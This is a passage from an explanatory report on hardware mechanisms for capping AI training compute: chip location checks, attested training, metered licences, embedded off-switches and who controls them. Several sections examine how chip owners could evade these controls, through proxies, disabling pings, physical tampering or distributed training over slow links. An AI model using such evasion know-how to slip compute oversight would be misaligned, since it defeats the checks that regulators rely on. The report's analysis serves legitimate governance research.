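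Rehman also objects that the text specifies "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, giving owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The bill allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without such a record, the central list of intended locations that CSET considers necessary would not exist.

To address fears of surveillance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That answers the privacy objection, but it means that a company that may have sold a suspicious chip would be the first to judge the evidence.

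By October 2026 the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate's version had left committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills senators were considering adding to the Senate version. Negotiators expected to release a final text in December. On 5 December two House panels were still urging Congress to pass an export-control law by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

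### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim of infeasibility matters legally because the committee's text limits the first round of requirements to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A company that persuaded the Commerce Department that pings were infeasible might avoid them.

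Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says that Nvidia takes a different view in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, as Newsroom America noted. Foster has an obvious interest in saying so. But Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that its chips could transmit limited data about their location, and Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought the update would not take much work.

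In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, made a broader case against tracking, arguing that location beacons would give hackers a new target, that owners could route pings through proxies or disable them, and that honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers adapted. The point about proxies is wrong for timed pings. A proxy beside the landmark cannot sign the random number without the key, so it has to forward the number to the real chip, and the extra distance lengthens the response time. Disabling the pings is a better objection, since pings can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. Hoefer also pointed out that a chip's location doesn't show whom it serves, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

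Some of the industry's resistance is about sales more than engineering, since even a technically easy method could drive buyers away. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and foreign customers who distrust American hardware may buy from Huawei instead. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported this concern alongside a letter in which industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome".

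### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions from House lawmakers, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers whose business is renting out AI chips. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. The company will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

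The tool estimates location from communication delays and other server data, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia did not explain the method in its announcement. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider package as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

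Checking the location of chips now seems feasible, at least where the customer cooperates. It is less clear whether Nvidia's tool will stop much smuggling. The tool covers cloud companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, but the typical smuggler is a distributor or shell company that never installs the chips. Nvidia also both sells the chips and provides the tool, which is the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wanted a third party to remove.

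### What location adds to a compute cap

For Aguirre's purposes, location is most useful for setting an upper limit on what a group of chips could have computed. Brass and Aarne suggested that regulators could look for large concentrations of chips in one region and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained there. Suppose a regulator finds 10,000 H100s near one city. At their 16-bit peak, they perform 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s together, so they would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The regulator could therefore focus on larger sites.

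The estimated time halves if the chips use 8-bit numbers. Pings accurate to tens of kilometres at best cannot show whether the chips are in one building or ten. The limit also covers only the arithmetic done at that site, while Aguirre's total includes the arithmetic used to train any larger model elsewhere whose output the new model learned from.

A location check can't establish who is using a chip or for what. Chinese companies have been renting advanced Nvidia chips in countries where the chips are legal, and all of those chips would pass a location check. The Commerce Department announced rules against this practice on 16 November 2026 (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*). The problem is broader for a compute cap, because a chip in any approved data centre could be used to train a model that exceeds the cap.

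The Chip Security Act is also limited to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. An American developer's cluster inside the United States would need no security mechanism, however large it was, even though Aguirre's cap would apply to that cluster first.

The bill and Aguirre's scheme also differ in what happens when a check fails. According to Reuters, before the bill was introduced Foster also planned to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The committee's version requires only verification and reporting, and Transformer notes that it does not require a kill switch. If a chip in Malaysia stopped responding, and its owner could not explain or repair the fault in a reasonable time, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive a report and could send an inspector. Under Aguirre's scheme, the chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

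## Proving and limiting what a chip computes

The governor's other four functions concern what a chip computes: attested training, allow-listed connections, speed limits and metered licences.

### Attested training

With attested training, a developer can prove which code and data went into a model and how much computation it took. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes how future chips could produce this proof. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would sign a receipt for each piece of work.

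Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to an intermediate result. Their receipts combine into one for 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which travels with the result to the next chip. By the end of training, the receipts add up to the total compute used for the finished model. A developer who wanted to keep that figure secret could instead release just a signed statement that it was below 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

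Receipts could also help show that a developer has not trained a secret model. The developer would account for the full capacity of its data centres, including idle time, and any chip-hours without a receipt would set an upper limit on the size of a hidden run.

The weak point is that receipts can miss the computation used to produce data from outside. The small model in the distillation example learned from a large model's text. If the company ran the large model on chips without guarantee processors, that text would arrive as an ordinary file, and the receipts would show only a fourteenth of the true total. Petrie and colleagues list uncounted computation brought in through training data as an open problem, though they expect someone to solve it.

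Current chips can do a small part of this. Nvidia's H100 has keys fixed at manufacture, runs only signed firmware and can attest to its own state. But as of April 2025, its secure mode did not cover work shared among several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

### Cluster limits and speed limits

An allow-list restricts which other chips a chip can exchange data with. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, drawing on a 2024 workshop of hardware and policy researchers. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed pod of chips that have fast links to each other and only slow links to anything else. In the other, chips check each other's cryptographic identity before connecting, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed to connect. The fixed pod is simpler, but chips in large clusters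 often fail, and it is unclear how an owner could replace one without creating a way to add more.

Aguirre chose this method because training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, but that requirement is weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to frontier models. If they can, limiting fast connections will not limit the size of a training run.

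Aguirre suggests that allow-lists could also enforce the speed limit. A list of about 100,000 H100s would keep one cluster within his cap at 16-bit precision. But several clusters could each run a copy of a model, and the copies could work together by exchanging text, which takes very little bandwidth. Under Appendix A, the computation in every cluster that contributed to an answer would count toward the limit. The chips could not detect that the copies were working together, because a chip cannot determine whether the network it is running is a whole system or one module of a larger one.

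### Metered licences and the governor

The permission rule for clusters that can reach 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s comes from Appendix B, in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*. It applies to chips joined by high-speed connections. The chips would send the governor telemetry on their usage and requests to compute more.

The scheme uses expiring permission because the owner controls everything that reaches the chip and could easily block a stop command. If the owner blocks a licence, the chip only stops sooner.

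A licensing system needs a meter, a licence and a way to slow or stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues would have each licence carry the governor's signature, a serial number and the identity of a single chip. The serial number would let the chip reject old licences, and the identity would stop owners from sharing a licence between chips. When a licence expires, the chip could shut down or slow sharply. A 2024 RAND proposal would have cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

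The size of each licence determines how much control this gives. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take 116 days to reach the cap on total computation, so daily licences would give a governor more than a hundred chances to stop the run.

But the governor would have to identify all this work as belonging to one model. The same count of operations could come from training one large model, training ten small ones or answering customers' questions. Research that Ansari cites found that software can recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Recognizing training also wouldn't identify the model being trained. A cap on each model therefore requires attested training as well as a meter.

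### What FLI and Mithril Security built

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Mithril Security released AIGovTool, a working demonstration on Intel processors with SGX, a secure enclave technology. FLI's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes its scenario, in which a custodian lends a valuable model to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own machines but must not be able to copy the weights.

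In the process that Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes, the borrower's enclave first sends the custodian cryptographic evidence that it is genuine and is running the agreed code. The custodian then sends the model in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt it. Before answering a query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has budget left. If the custodian turns that server off, the enclave stops answering. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

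The demonstration showed that existing hardware could meter a model and switch it off remotely. An article on the CNAS website (2024) cited it as a sign that its own ideas for chip controls "aren't entirely theoretical". But the budget was measured in queries rather than FLOP, and the model ran on general-purpose processors instead of AI chips. FLI said the system was not ready for use because of its performance and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

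A larger gap between the demonstration and the essay is that the off-switch stopped only a model that the custodian had lent. The borrower's processor kept working and could have run anything else. Aguirre's caps have to stop developers from running their own models on their own chips, and a developer could avoid this kind of control by not using the enclave.

AIGovTool only ran a finished model. FLI and Mithril covered training in a companion post, with the goal of proving cryptographically that a model came from particular code and data. FLI says such a proof could also show how many times the training run went through the data, and so whether it crossed a compute threshold. The proof would cover one training run, but not the computation used to generate any machine-written text in the data.

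### Petrie's embedded off-switch

FLI's James Petrie has since designed a switch for the chip itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Each block works on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block disables the small piece of the chip's logic that it controls.
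2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes on to whoever authorizes the chip.
3. The authorizer signs the number with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and enables its piece of logic. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the logic stops again.

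The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day for five years, the authorizer would issue about 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences. The chance that a new number matches an old one would be around 10<sup>−25</sup>. The block stores only a public key, which can't be used to forge licences, so the main design, unlike location checks and attestation, does not depend on keeping a secret inside the chip.

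Petrie uses thousands of blocks so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks in every chip without damaging the logic around them, which might, for example, route data. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari thinks space is tight because defences against physical attacks also need room. But even if the blocks were ten times larger, they would take up only 5 percent of the chip.

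Nobody appears to have built such a chip. Petrie's paper presents a design and reports no prototype or test. The design depends heavily on the authorizer's private key. A thief with the key could unlock every chip, and if all copies were lost, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to use the key together. In the basic design, the authorizer approves a chip regardless of what it runs, though Petrie suggests later versions could approve specific models.

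In April 2026, after President Trump said "there should be" safeguards such as an AI kill switch, Aguirre replied that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) "has prototyped these capabilities itself" and that Nvidia could surely do the same at scale. *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (FLI, 2026) gives no details of the prototype. AIGovTool partly fits the description, since its custodian could cut off a model remotely. Petrie is also working at FLI on off-switches for AI chips, so there may be newer prototypes. But AIGovTool does not show that Nvidia could easily build a switch that works against a chip's owner.

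### Are current chips good enough?

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips "already contain the hardware capabilities needed for a first version". Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, including close equivalents of most of the ones in the essay:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attested training | Requires R&D | Covering thousands of chips at once |
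| Cluster limits built into chips | Speculative | Training over slow connections |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Protecting the counter from the owner |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D | Years of chip design and replacement |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no rule for a party that fails to respond |

Ansari's assessment is the most independent of these, since Petrie also co-wrote the O'Gara paper, but Ansari still relies on Petrie's designs for much of the detail.

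Aguirre's claim is reasonable if the first version only has to work on companies that mostly obey the law. The H100 already counts its operations, and a firmware update could tie those counts to a licence. Ansari calls this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, but also says it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

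A stronger version, with metering on the chip, would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Appendix B gives manufacturers about a year for the first American stage, which leaves time only for software and firmware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that versions of the technology for the licensed chips CNAS proposed in 2024 exist, but that, according to CNAS, they still need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.

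The comparison with phones understates the problem. A phone's owner wants the lock to work because it protects against thieves, but the lock on an AI chip would restrain the owner, who has physical access to the chip, as much time as needed, and possibly the resources of a government with its own chip laboratories. Games consoles that reject pirated games are a closer comparison, and owners have often defeated these protections. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protections of commercial secure enclaves, including SGX. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

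The controls could still be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly take apart and alter, one by one, the thousands of chips needed for a model near the cap. A backdoor added during design or manufacture would be a greater danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run. For states, Ansari therefore recommends chips that reveal tampering, so that inspectors can detect cheating afterwards. This depends on the state letting inspectors in, and it would not deter a government that didn't mind being caught.

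Stronger enclosures erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip when someone opens them, but a false alarm would do the same to an honest owner's chip. If one in 1,000 enclosures gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about two chips a week. The enclosures also have to let out the heat from an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts, while much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

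### Chips that rival states could trust

A treaty between the United States and China would need more than tamper-resistant chips, because each side would suspect the other of building in a backdoor. China would have to trust that American chips had no hidden off-switch, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese chips counted computation accurately. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Publishing a chip's design would help, but inspectors could still miss a subtle flaw, especially in the physical defences.

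One proposed solution is for the rivals to design the security parts together and justify every choice to each other. Another is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then falsify a result alone, but each might gain a way to shut down the other's chips, since a hidden fault in either processor could cause a mismatch.

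The forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that mutually trusted chips are probably unworkable, but that rivals can agree to physical inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips, using optical splitters that copy a data centre's traffic to a device that records fingerprints of it. A cluster of 100,000 chips might send about 40 gigabytes of answers a second, which off-the-shelf equipment can handle. The proposal is still a concept.

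The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors check the logs by re-running a fraction of the work on hardware both sides trust. The rivals would need to trust the hardware in one facility instead of every chip in the world. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states that made a serious effort could use special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre to verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years.

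Petrie is working on both approaches at FLI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie*. One project develops hardware that both sides trust, and another develops ways to verify computation when each side trusts only its own hardware. The second looks more promising for a treaty in the near term, but it would only detect violations, while the off-switch in Aguirre's plan would also stop them.

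### Who controls the switch

A governor that can stop dangerous training can also stop a political opponent's data centre or a rival country's economy. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse". Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because the few countries that produce the chips, above all the United States, would control it.

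Aguirre offers three safeguards: the governor would see only telemetry, anyone could inspect the software, and several governors could share control. Restricting the governor to telemetry protects privacy but does little to limit its power, since a governor can refuse to license a model without having access to the model. The restriction also conflicts with the cap, because usage telemetry alone cannot show which model a computation was for. A governor trying to enforce the cap would soon want more information.

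Inspectable software is realistic. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how all sides could inspect code before running it on private data. But inspection covers only the current version, and whoever can force updates onto the chips could add surveillance or new restrictions later. An early plan for the guarantee processor would have blocked such changes permanently, but Petrie and colleagues concluded this was probably not feasible, at least in the first versions.

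Sharing control is the strongest of the three replies, but its effect depends on how many governors must sign. If all five must sign, no smaller group can secretly approve a dangerous run, but any one governor can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, no single governor can shut down chips, but each can approve its own country's violations. If three must sign, a majority can do both. The United States and China would each want to veto the other's training runs without having its own vetoed, and no signature threshold allows both to do so.

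Petrie and colleagues would limit the power to refuse computation by letting chips always run in small clusters, and always run certain approved programs, even without a licence. They compare these guarantees to a bill of rights. The guarantees would be hard to revoke, but any loophole in them would also be hard to close. Alternatively, states could use the chips only to verify claims, not to block computation, which Petrie and colleagues say would give governments no new coercive power. Under this arrangement, the chips of a country that broke the cap would keep running, but the country would have to answer to its rivals.
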